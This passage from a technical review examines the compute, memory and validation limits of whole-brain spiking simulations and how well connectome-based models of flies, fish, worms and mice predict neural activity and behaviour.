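Lu, Du and colleagues (2022; final journal version 2024), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, describe a network of 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses running on 14,012 graphics chips (GPUs). They scanned a co-author's brain and divided the scan into 23,863 small cubes, or voxels. They assigned neurons to each voxel according to its volume of grey matter. To set how likely neurons in different voxels were to connect, they used diffusion imaging, which traces bundles of nerve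 fibres from the way water moves along them.

The network ran 65 times slower than real time when its neurons fired about 7 times per second, and 118.8 times slower at 30 times per second. Lu and colleagues give the machine's peak speed, 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, but no sustained speed, so multiplying the peak by the slowdown gives only an upper limit on the operations per simulated second. The last column below uses the time-driven formula, with 0.1-millisecond steps and 10 operations per update.

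| Spikes per neuron per second | Slowdown factor | Upper limit (operations per simulated second) | Time-driven formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 65 | 9.8 × 10^18 | 1.2 × 10^16 |
| 15 | 78.8 | 1.2 × 10^19 | 1.6 × 10^16 |
| 30 | 118.8 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 2.3 × 10^16 |

The upper limit happens to match Zanichelli and colleagues' estimate of 10^19, but this doesn't confirm it. Lu's program updates synapses only when spikes arrive, and by the formula it needed only about 1/800 of the operations the machine could have performed in that time.

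The reported number of synapses may also be too high. Lu and colleagues give each neuron an average of 1,000 inputs in the cortex and 100 in the cerebellum, which adds up to 23.9 trillion connections, exactly half the 47.8 trillion they report. Each connection acts through two types of receptor, so they may have counted each one twice. The GPUs also seem to have too little memory for 47.8 trillion synapses. Their combined 224 terabytes would allow 4.7 bytes per synapse, but identifying the GPU and neuron at the other end takes about 5 bytes.

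In their commentary *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, Wang and Aimone (2024) note that the run covered about a tenth of the brain's synapses on about a tenth of an exascale machine. They conclude that today's largest computers are in the right range for modelling every synapse. That is reasonable if the model can run slowly, but the comparison leaves out the slowdown factor of 65 or more.

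*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about twice as many synapses as Lu and colleagues reported. The simulation ran on 18,432 of the 22,680 nodes of LineShine, the fastest machine on the TOP500, and sustained 24.44 petaFLOP/s, about 1.1% of those nodes' peak. The whole machine reaches a similar speed, 22 petaFLOP/s, on HPCG, the benchmark with scattered data, compared with 2,198 petaFLOP/s on Linpack.

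Feng and colleagues don't state how much brain time their run covered, so its slowdown factor is unknown. The main computation took about 2,900 seconds at 24.44 petaFLOP/s, or about 7 × 10^19 operations. If the run covered 10 seconds of brain time, it was about 290 times slower than real time, and each simulated second took about 7 × 10^18 operations. If it covered 100 seconds, it was about 29 times slower, and each simulated second took about 7 × 10^17 operations.

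Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, expect their program, NEST GPU, to run a third network of similar size on the European supercomputer JUPITER. It would have 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about the size of the human cortex. The largest network they ran had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, on 1,024 GPUs of the Italian machine Leonardo. Feng and colleagues do not mention a JUPITER run in their 2026 survey of the largest simulations.

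Golosio and colleagues tested whether larger networks would fit in memory by having four GPUs build their share of a large network as though the rest existed. This test measures memory use and construction time, but not how fast the full network would run, because no spikes travel. At the test network's firing rate of 8 spikes per second, the time-driven formula gives about 10^16 operations per simulated second for the planned JUPITER network. Golosio and colleagues also ran a 4.13-million-neuron model of 32 visual areas of the macaque cortex on 32 GPUs, about 15 times slower than real time.

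### Why memory and communication set the limit

When the firing rate in Lu's runs rose more than fourfold, from 7 to 30 spikes per second, the slowdown factor less than doubled. A straight line through these two points suggests that, at 7 spikes per second, about three quarters of the running time did not depend on the number of spikes. Part of that time went to updating neurons, and part was probably spent waiting, because at each step every GPU must wait for the slowest one to finish.

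Sending spikes is inefficient because the messages are tiny and go to many destinations. Feng and colleagues divided their neurons among 294,912 processes, with about 290,000 neurons in each. On average, a process sends spikes to 19,000 others in messages of only 357 bytes. Network links reach full speed with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes, so messages this small use about 4% of the available bandwidth.

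CerebroSim therefore bundles messages that are going the same way and relays them in several hops. It also takes advantage of the time a spike needs to travel down an axon, which averages 76 time steps in this model. The program can send a spike at any point before it is due, while the processors do other work. These measures made the whole simulation 59% to 262% faster than a version with standard communication routines, which send every process many spikes it doesn't need.

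Lu and colleagues used similar routing. They placed neurons that communicate a lot on the same GPU and sent messages between distant groups of GPUs through a few bridge GPUs. This placement cut the heaviest traffic between GPUs by up to half.

When a spike arrives, the receiving process has to look up the synapses it affects, and the speed of this step is limited by how fast it can read memory. A synapse takes up about 8 bytes, with 37 bits to identify the target among 86 billion neurons and the rest for the weight and the delay. Delivering the spike takes little more than one addition per synapse, or about one operation for every 8 bytes read. A LineShine node can do 120.6 trillion operations per second but can read only about 8 trillion bytes per second from its fastest memory, so it needs about 15 operations per byte to reach peak speed. A program that only delivered spikes would stay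 below 1% of that speed, even if it read memory in perfect order.

The synapses of one sending neuron can be stored side by side in memory, but their target neurons are scattered, so the program keeps jumping between distant addresses. If two spikes reach the same neuron at the same moment and two processor cores add their contributions simultaneously, one contribution can be lost. CerebroSim avoids this loss by giving each core its own set of target neurons.

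Memory bandwidth also makes it impractical to update every synapse at every step. With 10^14 synapses of 8 bytes each, the program would have to read 8 × 10^18 bytes per simulated second. On the nodes that Feng and colleagues used, the reading alone would make the simulation more than 50 times slower than real time.

### Hardware that keeps memory next to the processor

If fetching data is the bottleneck, one remedy is to give each processor core its own small, fast memory. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues tried this on Graphcore's AI chips in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026). They simulated the field's standard benchmark, a model of the cortex beneath one square millimetre of surface, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. On four chips, the simulation ran 22.7 times faster than real time, a record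 for this circuit.

*Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) traces the history of this benchmark. In 2018, the fastest ordinary processors in the comparison took about 2.5 seconds per simulated second, while SpiNNaker, a neuromorphic machine (hardware built for spiking networks), took 20 seconds. By 2023, a cluster of 35 reprogrammable chips ran the circuit 20 times faster than real time, and energy use had also fallen.

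| Year | Hardware | Slowdown factor | Energy per synaptic event (nanojoules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Ordinary processors, 12 nodes | 2.5 | 9,941 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker | 1 | 601 |
| 2023 | One gaming GPU | 0.27 | 74 |
| 2023 | 35 reprogrammable chips | 0.05 | 48 |
| 2026 | Four Graphcore chips | 0.044 | 13 |

A synaptic event is the delivery of one spike across one synapse. The energy figures are not strictly comparable, because the Graphcore figure covers only the chips, while some of the others include whole boards or systems. As a rough guide, if a human-sized network with 10^14 synaptic events per second could run in real time, it would draw about a gigawatt at the 2018 figure for ordinary processors and 1.3 megawatts at the Graphcore figure, which is about 3% of LineShine's 42.2 megawatts.

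This speed doesn't carry over to a whole brain. The benchmark circuit needs at least four chips, so 10^14 synapses would take about 1.3 million. More chips also mean more communication. When Schöfmann and colleagues went from four chips to eight, the speed dropped from 22.7 to at most 15.6 times real time.

Neuromorphic machines have the same capacity problem. Hala Point, which Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Holding 10^14 synapses would take about 780 such machines. Hala Point also averages only about 110 synapses per neuron, while neurons in the cortex have thousands.

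Specialised hardware also restricts which models can be run. Schöfmann and colleagues note that Intel's Loihi chips and IBM's TrueNorth limit the precision of weights and the choice of delays. Each German BrainScaleS-2 chip has 131,072 synapses, so even the one-square-millimetre circuit would need more than 2,000 chips. A researcher who doesn't yet know which biological details matter may reasonably prefer a slower machine that can run any model.

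### Storing synapses or regenerating them

A program can also avoid the memory problem by not storing the synapses. In most large models, a random number generator sets each neuron's targets, weights and delays according to statistical rules. A generator that starts from the same number (its seed) always produces the same sequence, so the program can discard a neuron's synapses and recreate them each time the neuron spikes. Izhikevich's early simulation worked this way.

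CerebroSim can regenerate synapses when they are needed instead of storing them. In a test on 0.78% of the brain, regeneration cut memory use to 21.8% of what a conventional format needed, with little effect on running time. Storing the synapses with a better index cut memory use to 65%. Golosio and colleagues write that Lu's program doesn't store individual synapses either, but Lu's supplement describes a table with an entry for every connection.

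Regeneration works only if the synapses never change and it doesn't matter which particular ones the model has. As far as anyone knows, a person's memories depend on which of their synapses are strong and which are weak, and a formula cannot reproduce that pattern. A 64-bit seed can select at most 2^64 different networks. Even with only two possible strengths per synapse, 10^14 synapses can be set in 2^(10^14) ways, so the chance that some seed yields a given person's brain is effectively zero. Storing only the exceptions to the formula does not help, because the wiring of a real brain did not come from the generator and nearly every synapse would be an exception.

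Storing a network's synapses doesn't reproduce a particular person's brain if the synapses were generated from statistics. Lu's network is based on one man's scans, but only about 4 million pairs of voxels, or about 0.72% of the possible pairs, have a connection. The values for those pairs are nearly all the information the model has about his long-range wiring. The generator drew the individual synapses at random, with weights spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the model has the approximate layout of his brain but nothing he has learned.

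To emulate a particular person, the machine has to store every synapse. At 8 bytes each, 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses need 1.4 to 2.6 petabytes. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates about 2 petabytes, based on 1.7 × 10^14 synapses at 100 bits each. El Capitan's 5.4 petabytes of fast memory would be enough.

A model that learns needs more memory, because it also has to record each synapse's recent activity. The post estimates that such a model would need 3 to 5 petabytes and 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips, mainly for their memory. But at 80 gigabytes per chip, 3 to 5 petabytes would fill 37,500 to 62,500 chips. The post's lower chip counts would require compressing the synapse data or leaving some synapses out.

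Much of this storage may turn out to be unnecessary. Thomas Landauer estimated that a person's learned knowledge takes up less than 200 megabytes, which suggests that most synaptic detail doesn't encode anything the person knows. But nobody can yet tell which details an emulator could omit, so it would have to keep all of them.

### What researchers have tested these models against

Many of the published checks show that a program solves its equations correctly, but they provide little evidence that the equations describe a brain. Schöfmann and colleagues compared their results with those of NEST, an established simulator for ordinary processors. Golosio and colleagues compared the new version of their program with the old one. Lu and colleagues compared their one-millisecond time step with one a thousand times shorter, in a network of 1,000 neurons. After one simulated second the voltages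 differed by about 5%, and the error grows over longer periods.

Researchers check simulations of the benchmark circuit by comparing firing rates, the irregularity of spikes and the correlations between neurons with reference data. Senk and colleagues report that replacing every synaptic weight with the average for its population leaves these correlations unchanged. A theory that tracks only whole populations of neurons also reproduces the main statistics. A model can therefore pass these tests without having the right individual synapses, which it would need to predict a particular person.

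Feng and colleagues offer even less evidence for their human-sized network. They show the spikes of 5,638 neurons from four voxels in an epileptic and a normal version of the model, and describe how the patterns differ. They do not quantitatively compare the model with brain recordings, and they acknowledge that the output of spiking models does not yet match brain scans well.

Lu and colleagues compared their model with a person using functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. With the subject at rest, the simulated and recorded signals had an average correlation of 0.93. But the program adjusted synaptic strengths throughout to follow those same recordings, so the correlation shows how well the model can track a signal. Predicting recordings it had not been fitted to would be a harder test.

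Lu and colleagues fitted the model's settings on a network of 200 million neurons with 100 synapses each, 1/430 as many neurons as in the full model. They found that larger networks with the same settings gave very similar signals, so they could avoid fitting the full network, which would take a great deal of computation. The similarity also means that functional MRI can't show whether the other 85.8 billion neurons add anything.

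They then had the subject rate how pleasant he found 30 pictures. They adjusted the input to the model's primary visual area until that area's activity matched his scans, and let the signals spread through the rest of the network. The model's activity had a correlation with his recorded activity of 0.98 in the visual area, where they had fitted the model, and 0.53 on average across the brain. They used a linear formula trained on his real brain activity to estimate his ratings from the model's activity. The estimates had a correlation of 0.575 with his ratings, so they account for about a third of the variation in the ratings.

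The spiking model of the man's brain predicted his ratings of the pictures, but it had first received the recorded response of his visual area to each picture. That signal may already have contained some of the information about his ratings. Finding out what the simulated neurons contributed would require comparing the model's predictions with those of a formula that estimates the ratings directly from the recorded activity, without any simulation.

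## What can a wiring diagram with simple neurons predict?

The human-sized networks in the largest simulations have mostly random synapses, so they can't show how well real wiring with simple neurons predicts a real animal. Researchers can test this in flies, fish and worms, whose brains are small enough to map synapse by synapse.

Researchers have tested whether models can predict three things: the response to a stimulus, such as which neurons become active when a fly tastes sugar; brain activity over the next few seconds, given the activity so far; and behaviour. A model can succeed at one and fail at another. For example, it might correctly predict which neurons sugar activates but not whether the fly will eat, because that also depends on how hungry the fly is.

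### Taste and grooming in the fly

The best-known success at level 4 is a model of the fruit fly's brain. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues built a network of 127,400 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons from a fly connectome (*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, 2024). The number of synapses between two neurons determines how strongly one affects the other. The sending neuron's transmitter, which software predicts from microscope images, determines whether the effect is excitatory or inhibitory.

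All neurons share the same threshold, leak and delay, with values from earlier fly studies. The only free parameter is the strength of a single synapse. At the value Shiu and colleagues chose, a resting neuron needs simultaneous spikes at about 160 excitatory synapses to fire. The time-driven formula, with 0.1-millisecond steps and 10 operations per update, gives about 1.3 × 10^10 operations per simulated second for the neurons, roughly a millionth of the figure for a human-sized network.

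In each test, Shiu and colleagues made a group of sensory neurons fire in the model and checked which others became active. For feeding, they mainly watched MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's mouthpart. They compared the results with earlier experiments and with new ones on living flies. Some of these experiments used optogenetics, which makes neurons respond to light so experimenters can switch them on or off. Others used calcium imaging, in which a fluorescent protein glows when a neuron is active.

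When the sugar-sensing neurons fired at 100 hertz, MN9 became active in every run. With randomly shuffled connection weights, MN9 became active in only 1 of 100 runs, so the result depends on the real wiring.

The grooming circuit shows that the model can predict effects that direct synapse counts alone would not. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect to aBN1, a neuron that triggers grooming, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate aBN1, and calcium imaging confirmed it. In the model, the second group also excites three neurons that inhibit aBN1, which may explain its weaker effect, but Shiu and colleagues had not tested this in flies.

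Of the model's 164 testable predictions, 91% were correct. This figure makes the model look better than it is, because 106 of the predictions come from a screen of cell types, most of which have no effect on the proboscis. The model was right about 101 of these, or 95%, but always predicting "no effect" would have been right about 92, or 87%. More impressively, the model found 10 of the 14 cell types that extend the proboscis, with only one false alarm. Outside the screen, 84% of the predictions were correct.

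Most of these predictions concern whether a neuron matters at all. Shiu and colleagues warn that the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate. Some of its errors arise because no neuron in the model fires unless something drives it, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. Adding background activity would take little compute at level 4. Other errors probably arise because the model leaves out neuromodulators. One cell type it got wrong, Usnea, appears to signal with neuropeptides (small protein-like molecules), since blocking a gene needed to make them had the same effect as silencing the cell.

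### Motion vision, with a task to fill in what the wiring leaves out

A connectome doesn't show how quickly a neuron responds or how strong each synapse is. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) tried to infer these properties from what the circuit is for. They modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. Like many of the real neurons, the model neurons have a voltage but don't spike. Cells of the same type share their properties, which leaves 734 unknown parameters.

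Lappalainen and colleagues trained the network to estimate motion in video clips, adjusting the unknown numbers to reduce its errors. They used no recordings of neural activity in training. They then compared the activity of the model's neurons with results from 26 published studies.

Some visual neurons respond mainly when the image gets brighter and others when it gets darker. Experiments had established this preference for 32 cell types. The median prediction of the ten best-trained networks was right for all 32, and the single best network was right for 30. The networks also correctly predicted which cells are the fly's known motion detectors, T4 and T5, and which directions of motion they respond to most.

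These results required both the wiring and the training. With real wiring and random values for the unknown numbers, the model still predicted the light or dark preferences well but predicted direction poorly. When trained networks were built using only information about which cell types connect to which, they predicted neural activity poorly.

Even together, wiring and task didn't always produce a single prediction. One type of T4 cell responds to upward motion in real flies, but across 50 trained networks it preferred upward motion in some, downward motion in others and neither in the rest. The networks with the correct preference had the lowest average error on the task, but it was less than half a percent below that of the networks with the opposite preference. A recording from this cell type would show which networks predict its preference correctly, and would also identify the networks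 with the right preferences for two of the cell types that feed into it.

This method would be harder to apply to the human brain, because researchers would need to know what each region computes before training a model to do it. The model also describes a typical fly rather than a particular individual, because Lappalainen and colleagues combined partial wiring data from separate datasets and repeated the same pattern across the eye.

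### Fitting a model to recordings

Researchers may not need the wiring if they can record the neurons they want to predict. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained an artificial neural network on recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching videos. The network is a surrogate model, meaning a model that needs little compute and is fitted to reproduce the outputs of a real system or a more compute-intensive model. It does not simulate the mouse's ion channels, spikes or synapses. A shared core turns the video into visual features, and a final stage combines these features to predict each recorded neuron's activity.

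Wang and colleagues trained the core on over 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. For each new mouse, they kept the core and fitted only the other parts. They measured the correlation between predicted and recorded responses to videos not used in training, then divided it by the highest correlation that the neurons' noise allows, so a perfect model scores 1. With less than 30 minutes of data from a new mouse, the median score across neurons was above 0.65. Models trained on that mouse alone needed more than an hour of data to reach that score. In another set of recordings, the medians ranged from 0.58 to 0.76. Squaring these scores suggests that the model captured about a third to a little over half of the variation that a perfect model could predict.

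The scores can't be compared directly with the fly model's 91%, because predicting how much each neuron responds from moment to moment is harder than predicting whether it responds at all. They also depend on which neurons the test includes. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, another study of mouse visual cortex, kept only the 14,504 of its 29,608 recorded neurons that responded reliably, so it provides little information about the other half.

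Wang and colleagues' model also worked on kinds of stimuli it wasn't trained on. For drifting striped patches, it scored above 0.55 after training on 16 minutes of a new mouse's responses to ordinary video. This partly answers the worry that a fitted simulation will fail in unfamiliar situations. But the model predicts only responses to a stimulus. It takes the mouse's running speed, pupil size and eye position as inputs, so it doesn't predict what the mouse will do.

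### Forecasting activity across a whole fish brain

A zebrafish larva is transparent, so a microscope can record activity across nearly its whole brain. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-hour recording of 71,721 neurons in one larva to test how well models forecast brain activity. A model is given 4 or 256 time steps of activity, each about 0.9 seconds long, and forecasts the next 32 steps, about 30 seconds. Its score is the average absolute difference between the predicted and recorded activity.

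Lueckmann and colleagues compared the models with two simple rules. One predicts that each neuron will stay at its recent average, and the other that it will respond as it did, on average, to earlier showings of the same stimulus. Most models beat both rules overall. But with only 4 steps of input, fewer than half of the runs (53 of 120) beat the second rule at the end of the 30 seconds. Among models that used each neuron's activity trace, those that could also use other neurons' activity did not clearly do better. A model that worked directly on the video did best with the short input.

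Nobody knows how much better forecasts could be, because nobody has measured the noise floor, which is how much a brain's activity varies when the same situation is repeated. Shorter forecasts are easier. The model in *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) predicts the next third of a second from the previous four seconds, with an average error below 0.02 in each neuron's probability of spiking.

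None of the original ZAPBench models used the fish's wiring, because its connectome was unfinished. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes an AI-written model that learned a substitute for the connectome from the activity data. Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* now offers draft wiring for about 140,000 neurons, along with activity recordings, from what appears to be the same fish, but researchers may not submit papers based on it before December 2027. *Connectivity and dynamics across an entire vertebrate brain* (Chen, 2026) describes matching activity to anatomy for most of a larva's neurons, but reports no forecasts. It is therefore still unknown whether models with the real wiring beat models that use only past activity.

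A study of a simulated fish circuit gives some reason to expect that a wiring diagram helps models predict responses to new stimuli. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) had an AI system write models of a simulated 36-unit circuit that controls how a fish responds to moving patterns. They trained the models on three kinds of motion and tested them on a fourth. Without the wiring, the best model beat standard forecasting methods almost tenfold on familiar patterns but did badly on the new one. Models that were given the connections between units, but not their strengths, did much better on the new pattern. The best of these also recovered the correct strengths and signs of the main connections.

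This appears to conflict with the mouse result, where a model without wiring data generalized to new stimuli. One possible reason is that the simulated recordings lasted less than seven minutes and showed only a few simple patterns, while the mouse model learned from 15 hours of varied video. Wiring data may help most when recordings are scarce. The simulated circuit was also unusually easy to identify because it was tiny, the experimenters could observe all of it, and the wiring they supplied was correct.

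In the same study, even the circuit's exact equations forecast activity less accurately than the simple averaging rule when they were run without sensory input. The simulated activity faded to rest, while in the actual run the moving pattern sustained the activity. Forecasting ongoing activity therefore requires information about what the animal will sense as well as how its brain works.

### Why the worm is still hard to predict

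The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram since the 1980s. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals differed from the predictions of models based on anatomy. Experiments with mutant worms showed that part of the difference comes from chemicals that travel between neurons outside synapses and so don't appear in a wiring diagram.

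Recordings could help fill the gaps, but *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) notes that each worm experiment captures only some of the neurons, so it is hard to learn a model of them all. Modellers therefore simplify. For example, *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) models about 15 neurons closely involved in crawling, which receive input from over 100 others, and uses brain recordings to set the model's parameters. The model reproduces the seemingly random switches between crawling forwards and backwards, which is easier than predicting when a particular worm will next turn back.

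The fly model's better results came from a different kind of test, so they don't show that a fly's brain is easier to predict than a worm's. Shiu and colleagues tested mostly yes-or-no predictions in two well-studied circuits, while Randi and colleagues measured the strength and timing of signals between thousands of pairs of neurons. The fly model also leaves out signalling outside synapses, and Shiu and colleagues expect it to do badly in circuits where such signalling is common.

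### Flies in simulated bodies

In March 2026 Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walks to food, stops to groom and then eats. Its chief executive appeared to confirm that the company had uploaded a fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a more modest result. Shiu's brain model receives simulated taste and touch signals, and a few of its output neurons steer a simulated body. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. Eon's team set by hand how strongly each output neuron affects turning or speed. They also connected Lappalainen's visual model, but they call its activity "decorative" because it barely affects behaviour.

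*No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* reports that neuroscientists objected strongly and that some accused Eon of misrepresentation. One problem was that the model had no nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of the spinal cord. Carboncopies called for agreed standards for judging such claims. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that two weeks after Eon's announcement, another group showed that a network based on a worm's connectome could control the same kind of simulated fly body. Training can make up for the wrong wiring, so lifelike movement is weak evidence that a brain model is correct.

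A later model avoids this problem because it isn't trained. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer et al., 2026) describes a network of 172,433 neurons from one fly's brain and nerve cord, with Shiu's parameters unchanged. One fixed rule turns smells and approaching objects into activity in sensory neurons. Another turns activity in leg motor neurons into steps, with certain brain neurons affecting how sharply the fly turns. The simulated fly had to find 32 odour sources in nine arenas with obstacles.

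| Version of the simulated fly | Share of odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Real wiring | 95% |
| Rewired, with each neuron's connection counts and signs kept | 18% |
| Real wiring, with the mushroom body (a smell and learning centre) damaged | 11% |
| Random walk at the same speed | 7% |
| Real fly model's leg commands replayed without sensory input | 2% |

The rewired fly used the same body and rules, so the difference between 95% and 18% must come from the wiring. This is stronger evidence than Eon's video, but it shows only that the simulated fly can do a task that real flies also do. Predicting behaviour would mean forecasting a real fly's path or choices.

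Minnick and colleagues also tested 15 known pathways without the simulated body, using criteria set in advance. Seven passed, four failed, and four gave only partial or conditional results. One of these last four, the escape pathway to a jumping muscle, worked only after they added an electrical connection that the wiring diagram lacks. In general, a pathway worked if it supplied at least about 2% of its target's input. Two of the seven passes were for steering neurons that correctly increased leg activity on one side, but in the simulated body this turned the fly the wrong way.

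Shiu's parameters also gave different results with the new wiring. In the original model, sugar-sensing neurons firing at 100 hertz reliably activated MN9. In the new one, they had to fire at 200 hertz, and the water-sensing neurons no longer activated MN9. The cause could be differences between the two flies or between the two reconstructions. Parameters that work for one connectome may therefore need adjusting for another, which would matter for modeling a particular individual.

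The model did worse at predicting ongoing activity. When a fly smells something, 5 to 10% of the main cells in its mushroom body respond. In the model, 68% responded to every odour, and most kept firing after the odour had gone. Weakening one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength brought the figure close to the real range. The software had also misidentified the transmitter of a cell type that normally suppresses this activity, so those cells excited their targets in the model. Such errors can be corrected without moving above level 4, but finding them required measurements from living flies.

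### Mammals

No mammal's connectome has been fully mapped, so nobody has been able to test whether a mammal's own wiring predicts its brain-wide activity or behaviour. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, which describes a finished map of the male fly's nervous system, notes that mapping a human brain is not yet possible.

The best predictions for individual neurons in mammals come from models fitted to recordings, such as Wang and colleagues', and cover responses in the parts of the cortex that were recorded. Wang and colleagues' model also used activity to predict the types of neurons in one heavily studied piece of mouse cortex, and related studies used the model to predict some of those neurons' connections. However, an emulation built from a brain scan has to work in the opposite direction, predicting activity from wiring.

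Zanichelli and colleagues call that second step unsolved. They expect maps of mammal brains to cover far more cells than recordings can, even though calcium imaging can now record the activity of about a million cortical neurons in a mouse. An emulator would have to use the structure and molecules of the unrecorded neurons to infer how they behave.

The closest result in humans comes from Lu and colleagues, who predicted one man's picture ratings without using a map of his actual synapses.

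## What do dendrites and ion channels cost, and what do they add?

Neurons at level 5 have branches and ion channels, which point neurons lack. Simulating a whole human brain this way takes roughly 10^21 operations per simulated second, about 100,000 times as many as an efficient network of point neurons. In tests so far, the extra detail has hardly improved predictions, but most of those tests made little use of the dendrites. Surrogate neurons may be able to reproduce what the dendrites do with about 10^18 operations per simulated second.

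### How a level 5 neuron works

Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published their equations in 1952, after experiments on the giant axon of the squid. Like the leaky integrate-and-fire model, the equations treat a patch of membrane as a capacitor, but they have three currents instead of a single leak, one for sodium ions, one for potassium ions and one for everything else.

C dV/dt = −g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L) + I

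Each g is the conductance when all channels of that type are open, and each E is the voltage at which that current stops flowing. The variables m, h and n range from 0 to 1 and measure what fraction of the channels' gates are open. A sodium channel conducts only if three m gates and one h gate are all open, so the fraction of open channels is m³h. A potassium channel has four n gates. neuronstar's *Comparison Between Neuron Models* writes the equation for m as

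dm/dt = α_m(V)(1 − m) − β_m(V) m

where α_m is the rate at which closed gates open and β_m is the rate at which open gates close. Both rates depend on the voltage. The equations for h and n have the same form, with different rates.

These equations produce a spike without a built-in threshold or reset. When input raises the voltage far enough, the m gates open within a fraction of a millisecond. Sodium flows in and raises the voltage further, which opens more m gates. The h and n gates respond more slowly. After about a millisecond, the h gates have closed and stopped the sodium current, and the n gates have opened and let potassium flow out, which brings the voltage back down. Cortical neurons have many more types of channel, and each type adds another current and usually one or two more gate variables.

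A branching cell also needs a rule for how voltage spreads. Wilfrid Rall, who developed the theory of dendrites in the 1950s and 1960s, treated each branch as a leaky electrical cable:

C ∂V/∂t = (a/2R) ∂²V/∂x² − (ionic currents)

Here a is the radius of the branch, R is the resistivity of the fluid inside it and x is the distance along it. The middle term means that current flows into a point when the average voltage on either side is higher than the voltage at that point. A program cannot compute the voltage at every point along a continuous cable, so it divides the branch into compartments. It solves the Hodgkin-Huxley equations in each compartment and adds a current between neighbours, proportional to the difference in their voltages.

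Level 5 needs shorter time steps than level 4. An integrate-and-fire program doesn't compute the shape of the spike, so steps of one millisecond can be enough. A Hodgkin-Huxley program has to compute the voltage as it rises and falls during the spike, which requires steps of about 0.1 milliseconds or less.

Short compartments can require even shorter time steps. The simplest method calculates each new voltage from the old ones, and it is unstable if the time step exceeds CR(Δx)²/a, where C is the membrane capacitance per unit area, R is the resistivity of the cell's interior, Δx is the compartment length and a is the branch radius. For a branch one micrometre thick with typical electrical properties, the limit is about 0.3 milliseconds with 100-micrometre compartments, but only 0.003 milliseconds with 10-micrometre compartments. Halving the compartment length doubles the number of compartments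 and quarters the longest stable step, so a simulation run at that limit takes eight times as much computation.

Most simulators avoid this problem by solving for all of a cell's new voltages together. Because dendrites branch but never form loops, a program can do this in one sweep from the tips to the cell body and one sweep back, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of compartments. NEURON, a widely used simulator, can also choose the compartments from the cell's anatomy and electrical properties, and adjust the time step to keep the error within a tolerance.

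### Counting the operations in one neuron

Most estimates of the compute needed to simulate ion channels go back to Izhikevich (2004), *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?* He counted the operations needed to simulate one millisecond of various model neurons, using the simplest numerical method and a time step he judged accurate enough for each.

| Model | Time step (ms) | Operations per step | Operations per simulated ms |
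|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Quadratic integrate-and-fire | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Izhikevich's own model | 1 | 13 | 13 |
| FitzHugh-Nagumo | 0.25 | 18 | 72 |
| Wilson | 0.25 | 45 | 180 |
| Morris-Lecar | 0.1 | 60 | 600 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 0.1 | 120 | 1,200 |

The models in the last four rows all trace the shape of the spike. The Hodgkin-Huxley count assumes that calculating an exponential takes only ten operations.

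Izhikevich also checked which of 20 firing patterns each model could produce, such as firing in bursts or firing when inhibition ends. The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron produces only three. The Hodgkin-Huxley model and Izhikevich's own can each produce all 20 with the right settings. He concluded that nobody should use leaky integrate-and-fire neurons in simulations, except to derive mathematical results. But the 20 patterns measure a model's versatility, and a model that can fire in bursts may still be wrong about when a particular cell will do so. The fly model that correctly predicted most responses to taste and touch uses only leaky integrate-and-fire neurons.

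In the table, Hodgkin-Huxley needs 92 times as much computation as Izhikevich's model, but a factor of ten comes from its shorter time step. If both models used steps of 0.1 milliseconds, the ratio would be about nine. Skocik and Long (2014), in *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*, worked out how short the steps must be for each model to be solved accurately. They concluded that the two models need a similar amount of computation, and that leaky integrate-and-fire needs the least.

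Later tests that scored accuracy and computation together reversed Izhikevich's order, with the Hodgkin-Huxley model needing less computation than his and being more accurate. One reason is that a model with a sudden reset makes an error at every spike, because the spike usually falls between two time steps. Shorter steps reduce this error but take more computation. *The step size impact on the computational cost of spiking neuron* found that the amount of computation follows a power law in the step size.

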